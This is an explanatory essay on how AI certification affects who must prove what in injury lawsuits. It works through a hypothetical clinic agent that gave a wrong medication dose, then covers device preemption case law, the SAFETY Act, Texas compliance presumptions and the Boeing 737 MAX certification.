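# Certification of AI deployments and the burden of proof after an incident

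## How a victim proves a claim, and where a certificate enters

To certify an AI deployment, an outside body checks the system as an organization actually uses it, meaning a particular model with its instructions, tools, data and users. The body issues a certificate if the system, or the company running it, meets criteria fixed in advance. Regulators and private firms have checked aircraft, medical devices and card payment systems this way for decades, and legislators and insurers are now trying to extend the practice to AI.

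An injured person who wants compensation has the burden of proof, which means she must prove certain facts in court and loses on any fact she fails to prove. Depending on the law that governs it, a certificate can block her claim, make the facts harder to prove, or make no difference. If the holder broke the certificate's terms, it can make them easier to prove.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI agent, a program that can look things up and act on its own, to answer its patients' messages between appointments. A developer trained the underlying language model and licenses it out. A software vendor built the agent on that model, wrote its standing instructions and connected it to the prescription records. A patient asks how much of her blood thinner to take, and the agent tells her two tablets a day, although her doctor prescribed one. She follows the message for six days and is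 hospitalized with internal bleeding. No one at the clinic saw the message before it went out.

### Fault and defect

The patient can argue that someone was careless, that the product was bad, or both.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), a standard instruction that judges read to juries, requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that she suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that negligence has two parts. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and its conduct must have fallen below the standard of care. Nobody will seriously dispute that a clinic owes a duty to its own patient, so the parties will argue about the standard of care, and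 specifically whether a competent clinic would let an agent send dose instructions that no nurse reads and no simple program compares with the prescription. Expert witnesses will testify about what other clinics do.

In a product liability claim, by contrast, the maker can be liable without fault. The plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect, meaning it lacked the safety people have a right to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law written by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, which state courts may adopt or ignore, recognizes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not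 reasonably safe. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings. If an agent sent a patient one message with a wrong dose, her lawyers would probably plead a design defect because the vendor shipped the same software to every customer, although a single wrong message somewhat resembles a manufacturing defect. A plausible safer alternative would be an agent that copies the dose from the record instead of composing it.

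What the victim must prove depends on where she sues. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Elsewhere she may first have to establish that the agent is a product. Mello and Guha found courts reluctant to apply product liability to software, which is intangible, and in one non-medical case a court threw out design claims on the ground that algorithms are not products.

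### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. One is the burden of production, the duty to present some evidence on a point. If a plaintiff cannot do that, the judge usually rules against them before any jury deliberates. The other is the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is the burden of proof in the strict sense, and it normally rests on the person who brings the claim.

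In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about special education, the outcome depended on which side had the duty to persuade. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted their school district to pay for private schooling. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal trial court held that the burden belonged to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief, but noted that very few cases end in such a tie.

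The parents had also argued that a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The Court accepted that courts sometimes follow this principle but declined to apply it, in part because the education statute already gave parents the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation. An injured patient has no such statute. She must rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the court can make each side hand over evidence, and pay an expert to interpret it. For her, the duty to produce evidence is probably the bigger of the two obstacles.

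### Why AI makes the proof harder

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the patient's expert can type the same question the next morning and get the correct dose. That proves very little either way, because a failure that occurs once in ten thousand messages will hardly ever recur when someone tests for it. Meanwhile, the developer replaces the model, the vendor rewrites the instructions, and the clinic adds a check the day after the accident. A defect claim has to be about the product as the maker supplied it, but unless someone kept the old version, the expert who opens the agent a year later is examining a different one.

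Responsibility is also divided among several parties. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, describe how developers, sellers and users shift liability among themselves through licenses and indemnity clauses, which are promises to cover another party's losses. These terms can also affect the victim's claim. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), one of the cases Mello and Guha discuss, heart-screening software wrongly classified a young adult as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The claim that the physicians should have scrutinized the result went to trial. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's license left the final decision to physicians.

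*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on injury claims over AI agents, treats the complete interaction log as the primary evidence: every input, output, tool call, intermediate reasoning step and change in the system's state, with timestamps. The log can help show where the error arose. If the agent never opened the prescription record, suspicion falls on the vendor's design. If the agent retrieved "one" and wrote "two", the model comes into question. If the record already had "two" in it, the agent may have done its job, and the mistake was a person's. But the clinic and its suppliers have the log, and the patient has only a message on her phone.

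Even with access to the log, a victim may be unable to prove the claim. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, a study from the European Commission's research center, examined hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They concluded that even if the defendant handed over documentation, training data and logs, an expert would struggle to prove fault or defect, because these systems learn statistical patterns that do not translate into a traceable cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more optimistic about the law, arguing that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools. But it concedes that even a detailed investigation, like the one after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, may not show whether the cause was poor human oversight, bad sensor programming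 or a flaw in the whole system.

How much this matters depends on how much explanation a court demands. Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect without proof of a specific one, when the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully account for it. A dose that contradicts a correct record seems to qualify. But Mello and Guha, who reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software had erred but not how and why. The court upheld the claim in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the plaintiffs could identify a particular fault, a drug-management screen that led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

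### The patient's task when nobody holds a certificate

Without a certificate, the patient must first prove that the agent sent the message, that the dose was wrong, and that the extra tablets caused the bleeding. Her medical records and the message should give her most of the proof she needs for this. To win against the clinic in negligence, she must also prove that a reasonably careful clinic would have put some check between the agent and its patients. I would guess that most lawyers would see this negligence claim as her best, because it does not require anyone to explain how the model works internally.

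To win against the vendor or the developer, the victim must prove that the agent counts as a product, that it was defective when the company supplied it, and, in most states, that a safer design was available. The defendants can answer that she should have read the label on the bottle. Except under rules like California's, they don't have to prove that the agent was safe.

### The parties around a certificate

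The developer and the vendor are makers. The clinic is the deployer, the organization that put the agent into use with real people. Certification brings in a certifier, which examines the product, the process or the organization and issues the certificate, usually for a fee from the company it examines. An accreditor examines the certifier rather than the agent, and formally recognizes it as competent and impartial. An insurer promises to cover the clinic's or the makers' losses, and may ask for a certificate before it sells or prices a policy.

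Which of them holds the certificate matters, and so does what it covers. If the developer holds one for its model, the certifier has probably never seen the vendor's instructions, let alone the clinic's decision to leave out the nurse.

### Five effects on the claim

From strongest to weakest for the holder, a certificate can have these effects on the patient's claim:

1. It bars the claim. She loses however bad the agent was, because a law closes the door. The route may be preemption, the displacement of state law, including injury claims, by federal law. It may also be a safe harbor, a rule that protects from some liability those who meet stated conditions.
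2. It creates a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The court starts from the position that the clinic took reasonable care, and she must show otherwise.
3. It is one piece of evidence. The jury hears about it and gives it whatever weight it likes.
4. It has no effect. The jury never hears about it.
5. Its absence or breach counts against the defendant, and the patient is the one who brings it up.

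Under the federal courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* has the same structure, and under it a party can meet the burden of production with evidence that would permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. A bare presumption that the clinic was careful therefore adds little to the patient's burden, since she already had to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the factfinder. The presumption matters when the statute behind it requires stronger proof from her than usual, or when it relieves the clinic of having to prove something, such as an affirmative defense (a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must establish).

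In most American courts, a safety approval is only evidence. Under the general rule in Section 4 of the Restatement, a jury may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation when deciding whether the product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a finding of defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, describes current negligence law in much the same way. The reasoning is that official standards set a minimum, and a careful company sometimes has to do more.

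Under the comments on section 4, a court may treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the very design issue in dispute, and resulted from a thorough, expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the maker gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed. Under the section itself, compliance counts only for the risks the rule was meant to reduce, so a certificate for the security of the clinic's patient data would not help the clinic in a case about a wrong dose.

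Pennsylvania treats evidence of compliance with standards differently. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Michael Sullivan fell through the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold and claimed that its design let users accidentally rotate the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge refused to let the manufacturer show that the scaffold met federal workplace safety rules and a private industry standard. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal agency inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defense counsel first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

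The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the verdict, though only three of the six participating justices joined the lead opinion; one concurred separately and two dissented. Under the lead opinion, proof that a standards body would approve the scaffold is inadmissible in a design claim of this kind, because it diverts the jury from the product to the maker's conduct and the standards body's judgment. Evidence of the physical attributes that earned the approval is presumably still admissible. On that reasoning, the vendor in the clinic case could not introduce its certificate but could introduce the test results. The ruling does not affect negligence claims, where the jury must judge the maker's conduct. It puts Pennsylvania in a minority, though the parties disagreed about its size. The manufacturer counted at least 45 states that admit such evidence, while Sullivan acknowledged fourteen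 other state high courts that do so in some circumstances.

Courts have long treated violation of a safety standard as negligence in itself, but compliance only as evidence of care, according to the law review article *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*. Section 4 extends this treatment to products, so a product that violates an applicable safety rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Similarly, under a draft instruction from the Judicial Council of California, if the defendant violated the law in question and the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, the jury must find negligence unless it also finds an excuse. European law uses presumptions to similar effect.

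These rules concern statutes and regulations, however, and many AI certificates are private and voluntary. A clinic that lets such a certificate lapse, or ignores its conditions, has broken no law. The patient can still offer the lapse as evidence that the clinic knew what precautions its certifier thought necessary and didn't take them, but she has the burden of persuading the jury.

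## Medical devices and the SAFETY Act: federal approval that blocks or tilts a claim

In the United States, official approval rarely bars an injury claim unless a statute provides for it. Congress passed such a statute for medical devices in 1976, and in 2002 it gave approved anti-terrorism products a defense that is nearly as strong. Several states have milder laws that require courts to presume that a product is safe, or its maker not liable, if the product met government standards.

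### Two routes to market for a medical device

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 after a series of device failures. The most notorious involved the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s and that caused serious infections and several deaths. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already approved new drugs, authority over medical devices and divided them into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III.

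In principle, a new Class III device needs premarket approval. The maker submits the studies it knows or should know about, a full description of the components and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks and approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. It can approve a very risky device if patients have no better alternative. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that affects safety.

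Most new Class III devices have avoided this review. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA reviewed them. It also admitted any new device that was "substantially equivalent" to an old one, to keep the makers of the old devices from having a monopoly. The maker files a notification, known as a 510(k) after a section of the original act, and the FDA compares the two devices. Premarket approval took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application, and a 510(k) review took an average of 20. In 2005 the FDA authorized 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32.

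The statute also has a preemption clause, which bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for it. The clause does not mention lawsuits, so courts had to decide whether a state's ordinary law of negligence and defective products counts as a "requirement", and what the FDA must have done for a federal requirement to exist.

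### Lohr: clearance leaves the claim alive

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker. Its lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart, was a Medtronic model that had reached the market through 510(k) in 1982. Surgeons implanted it in 1987, and at the end of 1990 the pacemaker failed, leaving her with a complete heart block that required emergency surgery. Her physician thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued in Florida, alleging that Medtronic had used defective materials and had not warned that the pacemaker tended to fail, although it knew of earlier failures. Medtronic replied that federal law barred the whole case. The trial court eventually agreed, and an appeals court revived only the claims about design.

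In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let all of the claims go forward. On the design claim, it held that the FDA had never required the pacemaker lead to take any particular form. In a 510(k) review, the FDA checks whether a new device is as safe as an old one, so if nobody has checked the old one, a dangerous device can be cleared because it resembles another dangerous one. In its clearance letter, the FDA told Medtronic that the decision did not "denote official FDA approval" and that suggesting otherwise would be misbranding, which violates federal law.

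The manufacturing and labeling claims were harder, because federal rules on both subjects applied to the lead, as they did to almost every other device. The rules required, for example, that makers have an adequate organizational structure and clean, suitably dressed staff. The Court found them too general to displace Florida's equally general duty to take care. It also held that a patient may sue over conduct that violates the federal requirements themselves, because awarding damages for such a violation adds a remedy without changing the maker's duties.

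The decision was less favorable to patients than it looked, because five Justices thought ordinary injury law could count as a state "requirement", the view that would defeat the next plaintiff. Four of them had dissented in part. The fifth, Justice Breyer, was in the majority, whose other four members doubted that injury law would often count. He imagined a federal rule that a hearing aid component must have a two-inch wire. If that rule would void a state regulation demanding a one-inch wire, he saw no reason why a jury should be able to award damages because the wire wasn't one inch long.

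### Riegel: full approval bars it

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor tried to open a blocked coronary artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter that had received premarket approval two years earlier. The label advised against using it in arteries as diseased and calcified as Riegel's, and warned against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it ruptured. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture, and she continued the case after his death.

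In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the dismissal of the main claims, so Medtronic never had to argue to a jury that the doctor had ignored the label. Justice Scalia reasoned first that premarket approval creates federal requirements specific to the device, because the FDA reviews the device for safety and then requires the maker to build it with almost no deviation from the approved specifications. He then reasoned that New York's law of negligence and defective products imposes state requirements, because a verdict for the patient means that the maker broke a duty set by the state. A verdict that the approved catheter should have been safer would therefore add to the federal requirements, which the preemption clause forbids.

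Scalia also argued that juries deserve less protection from preemption than state regulators do. He reasoned that a regulator can count the patients whom a risky but effective device will save, while a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design" because the patients who benefited are not in court.

Justice Stevens joined the result and most of the opinion but rejected this account of what Congress wanted. He found no sign in the law's history that anyone in 1976 thought injury suits were holding back new devices. He thought the clause's wording reached further than its drafters had foreseen.

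Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that Congress meant the clause only to bring state approval systems under FDA control. Some states had set up such systems before 1976 to fill the federal gap, and California's was the most ambitious. When Congress wrote the clause, thousands of women were suing, or about to sue, over the Dalkon Shield, and nobody in Congress suggested closing the courts to them. Her best evidence was that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet the drug statute has no preemption clause and courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue over approved drugs. Scalia answered that this difference counted against her, because Congress could have treated drugs and devices alike but wrote a clause only for devices.

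Scalia probably has the better argument on the text, but Ginsburg's objection about the consequences is difficult to answer. If an approved device injures a patient through a flaw that the FDA missed, the agency can withdraw its approval or order a recall, but the statute provides no compensation, and the patient may get nothing from the maker. Ginsburg would have let Medtronic show the approval to the jury as evidence of care, and would have barred the suit only if the company could identify an actual conflict between the patient's theory and what the FDA had approved. She also pointed out that the ruling does not settle what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

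Claims for breach of the federal requirements survived, as they had in *Lohr*. These are called parallel claims because the state duty matches the federal one. The patient must identify a requirement and prove that the maker departed from it and that the departure caused the injury. She has a claim if her catheter's wall was thinner than the approved specification, but not if the approved thickness is itself dangerous. The Riegels' case suggests how narrow this exception is. The trial court let them proceed with claims that Medtronic breached federal manufacturing standards and an express warranty, then ruled for the company on both before trial.

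### AI devices mostly come through the lighter route

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, according to a tabulation by the software company IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) had come through 510(k) and only 21 (1.3 percent) through premarket approval. The remaining 40 came through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that have no older equivalent but pose low or moderate risk. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete, but an independent study found a similar share for 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the study traced 1,376 of 1,430 devices authorized by the end of 2025 to that route.

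So only the makers behind the 21 entries with premarket approval can clearly rely on *Riegel*, and some of them may have more than one entry. The makers of the 1,553 cleared devices are in the same position as Medtronic in *Lohr*. Neither decision dealt with the De Novo route. A maker that used it could argue that the controls the FDA attached to its type of device are specific enough to displace state law, though only on the subjects those controls cover.

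Cleared AI devices also tend to have little clinical evidence behind them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device authorized up to December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. If a device's maker presents its clearance to a jury, the patient's lawyer can reply with figures like these.

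Software raises a further difficulty because the approved product keeps changing. Since late 2024 the FDA has had guidance on predetermined change control plans. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining an image reader on scans from a new machine. It also explains how it will test each new version, what results the version must achieve before release, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission, but any other change goes through the usual review. The plans are available on all three routes, and IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2 percent of new AI clearances had one by 2025.

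No Supreme Court decision covers an injury from an update made under such a plan. For a device with premarket approval, the maker would presumably keep its protection, because the FDA agreed to the method that produced the new version. Yet nobody at the FDA would have examined that version, which weakens the Court's premise that experts had weighed the risks and benefits of the product that hurt the patient. The plan may also help patients, because a maker that skips a promised test has departed from what the FDA authorized, and that departure can support a parallel claim. A skipped test is also easier to prove than a flaw in the model, provided the patient can get the test records in discovery.

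Language models that talk to patients may need yet another set of rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Premarket approval suits catheters because every unit is meant to be identical, but it is less clear what "almost no deviation" would mean for a program that words each answer afresh.

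### The SAFETY Act: how a seller gets protection

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made detectors or supplied guards risked facing claims far greater than the company was worth if there was another attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act, which limits those claims if the Department of Homeland Security has approved the technology in advance. "Technology" includes services, so a company that screens crowds at a stadium can apply, as can one that builds scanners.

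The seller sends the department a description of the technology and evidence that it works, such as test results and records of past use. It also reports its insurance and estimates what outsiders could claim if the technology failed during an attack. It must vouch for the accuracy of all this information.

Approval comes at two levels, the lower of which is designation. The department considers whether the technology is effective, whether the potential liability is so large that the seller would probably not deploy it without protection, and how exposed the public would be if it were not deployed. Designation lasts five to eight years and can be renewed, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. During that time, in any suit arising from an act of terrorism, victims cannot recover punitive damages, and they can recover for pain and distress only if they were physically hurt. Any insurance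 or other benefits they receive reduce what the seller owes them. The suits must go to federal court.

Designation also caps the seller's total liability for a single attack at the amount of liability insurance the department requires it to carry. The department cannot require more coverage than insurers offer on terms that would not, in the statute's phrase, "unreasonably distort the sales price" of the technology. The cap therefore depends on what insurers will sell and what customers will pay, not on the victims' losses. If the department requires $50 million of coverage and an attack causes $400 million of losses, the victims can recover at most $50 million from the seller, however careless it was.

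Certification is the higher level. The seller submits safety and hazard analyses, and the department reviews the design to determine whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe to use. A certified seller keeps all the benefits of designation and gains a rebuttable presumption that the government contractor defense applies. Ordinarily, a company using this defense must prove that it built equipment to precise government specifications and warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The holder of a SAFETY Act certificate doesn't have to prove this, and it can use the defense even if it sold the technology only to private customers.

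Under the U.S. Code (2023), a victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to the department. Raymond Biagini (2015), a lawyer who defends government contractors, reported official guidance that the certificate is the only evidence a seller needs to establish the presumption, and that the victim must show a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the government".

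This presumption is called rebuttable, but it is far stronger than the ordinary kind, because the evidence that would normally decide an injury case does not rebut it. A victim might prove that a certified scanner missed every third weapon and that a safer design was inexpensive and available, and she would still lose unless she could also prove that the seller had lied in its application, not just made an honest mistake. The protection does depend on the technology staying roughly as it was when reviewed. Under the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 rule, a designation ends if the seller changes the technology in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness.

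### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired into a concert crowd from a 32nd-floor suite at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds more. More than 4,400 people brought claims against MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, and many of them argued that better hotel security would have stopped him.

In July 2018 MGM sued the victims of the Las Vegas shooting, seeking no money but asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM had no SAFETY Act certificate of its own. The suits relied on Homeland Security's approval of services provided by Contemporary Services Corporation, MGM's main security provider at the concert (Pashkoff 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). The department has long held that victims may sue only the seller of an approved technology, not its customers. On that reading,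 the victims had no claim against MGM because it was a customer.

The argument had two weak points. First, the Act applies only to an act of terrorism, and neither the FBI nor Homeland Security had called the shooting one. MGM could argue that the statutory definition covers unlawful acts meant to cause mass injury and does not mention a political motive, but the definition also leaves it to the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine whether an act qualifies, and the Secretary had made no determination. Second, MGM wanted protection for its own conduct as a hotel operator based on a contractor's approval for guarding events. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, called the case the first test of the Act in 15 years and thought MGM was stretching it much too far.

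MGM dropped its suits after more than 18 months of private mediation, JD Supra reported. A Nevada judge approved an $800 million settlement in the fall of 2020. According to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020), MGM paid $49 million, its insurers paid the other $751 million, and the company admitted no liability. No court decided whether the shooting was terrorism under the Act or whether a contractor's approval can protect its customer. We also can't tell from the settlement how much the threat of a complete defense lowered the amount.

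### Texas: a presumption the victim can rebut

Under a 2003 Texas statute, a product's maker is presumed not liable for a flaw in design or labeling if the maker shows that the product complied with mandatory federal safety standards. Those standards must have applied when the product was made and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. The victim can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment that the standards were adequate. The statute, as published on FindLaw, also creates a separate presumption, with similar grounds for rebuttal, for products that a federal agency approved before sale after fully considering their risks and benefits. Neither presumption covers manufacturing defects.

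Courts have decided cases on whether a federal standard "governed the risk." In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), an airbag failed to open, and the plaintiffs blamed defective wiring connectors. The car met the federal airbag standard, but that standard measured how well an airbag protects people when it opens, not how often it fails to open. The Texas Supreme Court therefore held that Kia could not claim the presumption.

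Honda could claim the presumption in a 2024 case that shows how difficult it is to rebut. Sarah Milburn was riding in the middle of the third row of a Honda Odyssey that Uber had sent. The seat belt hung from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor so the seat could fold flat. The anchor was detached, and when Milburn buckled up, the belt crossed her chest but not her lap. A pickup truck hit the van and overturned it, the belt caught her neck, and she became quadriplegic. Her lawyers had asked 53 people to fasten the same belt with the anchor detached, and 50 did it wrong. The jury found that the design was defective and that the federal standard allowing it was inadequate, and the trial judge ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

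In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, the Supreme Court of Texas reversed the judgment by seven votes to two, and Milburn got nothing from Honda. In 2004, federal regulators had expressly allowed detachable belts in seats of this kind, and they had weighed the danger that passengers would misuse them against cost and cargo space. The standard therefore governed the risk. To prove the standard inadequate, Milburn had to show more than that the belt was defective, because otherwise the presumption would add nothing to what a plaintiff must already prove.

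Justice Devine, dissenting, read the majority as requiring a victim to show that the regulators' reasoning was arbitrary or incoherent, or that later developments, such as new technology or injury data, had made the standard obsolete. He thought this test almost impossible to pass and said it turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one. In his view, the statute left the adequacy of the standard to the jury. He pointed to Utah, where the same proof that establishes a defect also rebuts the presumption. Utah's courts still consider the presumption useful to manufacturers because juries are told to take compliance seriously.

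The majority is right that a presumption should have some effect, but its test shifts the trial's focus from the seat belt to the quality of a federal rulemaking 11 years before the crash. Few accident victims can afford an expert on that. About ten other states have comparable statutes, but only those of Oklahoma, which copies the Texas wording, and Kansas specify how a victim can rebut the presumption. Kansas uses a more familiar test, whether a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions.

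The Texas presumption depends on mandatory federal standards or federal approval, so a private certificate cannot trigger it. A private certificate could trigger the presumption in California's SB 813, the first bill to propose one for certified AI.

### The clinic's patient under each rule

Under the device law, the patient who received the wrong dose could sue the vendor over the agent's design if the agent had only 510(k) clearance or no authorization. If it had premarket approval, she would have to show that the vendor departed from what the FDA approved, perhaps by rewriting the agent's instructions without permission. Her negligence claim against the clinic should survive either way, because it concerns the clinic's decision to let messages go out unchecked.

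The SAFETY Act would not affect her case because a wrong dose is not an act of terrorism. If Congress copied the Act's certification rule for medical AI, she would have to prove that the vendor had deceived the government in its application, and the log of the message that injured her would be little help in proving that.

In Texas, the vendor could claim the presumption only if the agent had federal approval or met a mandatory federal standard that governed the risk of a wrong dose. The claimant would then have to prove that the standard or the approval process did not adequately protect the public, or that the vendor had withheld relevant information from regulators, and a single bad message is weak evidence of either.

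## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft and the claims that followed

Congress protected the makers of fully approved medical devices from most injury suits, but it never gave that protection to aircraft makers, whose products also need detailed federal approval. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the jets had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### How the regulator approves a design, and who does the checking

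Before an airline can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, its finding that the design meets federal safety standards. The maker and the agency first agree on which standards apply. The maker then proposes how to show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight, and does the work. Someone must decide, item by item, whether the results show compliance. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots need to fly the new model.

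The person who decides on compliance often works for the maker. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company make some of these findings on its behalf. At Boeing, the employees who make them are called authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to act for the FAA. The practical justification is that the agency has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates, and the people who built a system usually understand it best. But the FAA relies largely on the maker to tell it what is new or dangerous when it decides which findings to keep for itself.

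The MAX needed only an amended certificate. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on it. A changed aircraft must usually meet current standards in the areas the change affects, but the FAA can make exceptions where that would be impractical. It made one for the MAX, letting Boeing leave out a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common in new designs since 1982.

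### MCAS on its way through certification

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

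*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how this design passed certification. The staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. They found that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing's engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents.

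In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to call it an addition to speed trim, a function the 737 already had. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 MAX jets and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

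MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that also worked at low speed and could move it 2.5 degrees, because the plane's behavior near a stall did not meet the FAA's requirements. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

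After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had been so slow to respond. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016 a representative again raised the danger of faulty readings after a test flight, but colleagues discounted the concern and the FAA did not hear of it.

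The FAA also convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside panel with members from NASA and foreign aviation authorities, which delivered *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans properly, as AIN (2019) reported. It also found too few FAA specialists on the project and evidence of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority, according to Insurance Journal (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that the panel faulted Boeing for withholding key information from regulators and pilots. In Boeing's own 2016 survey of authorized representatives, 39 percent of respondents had already said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it.

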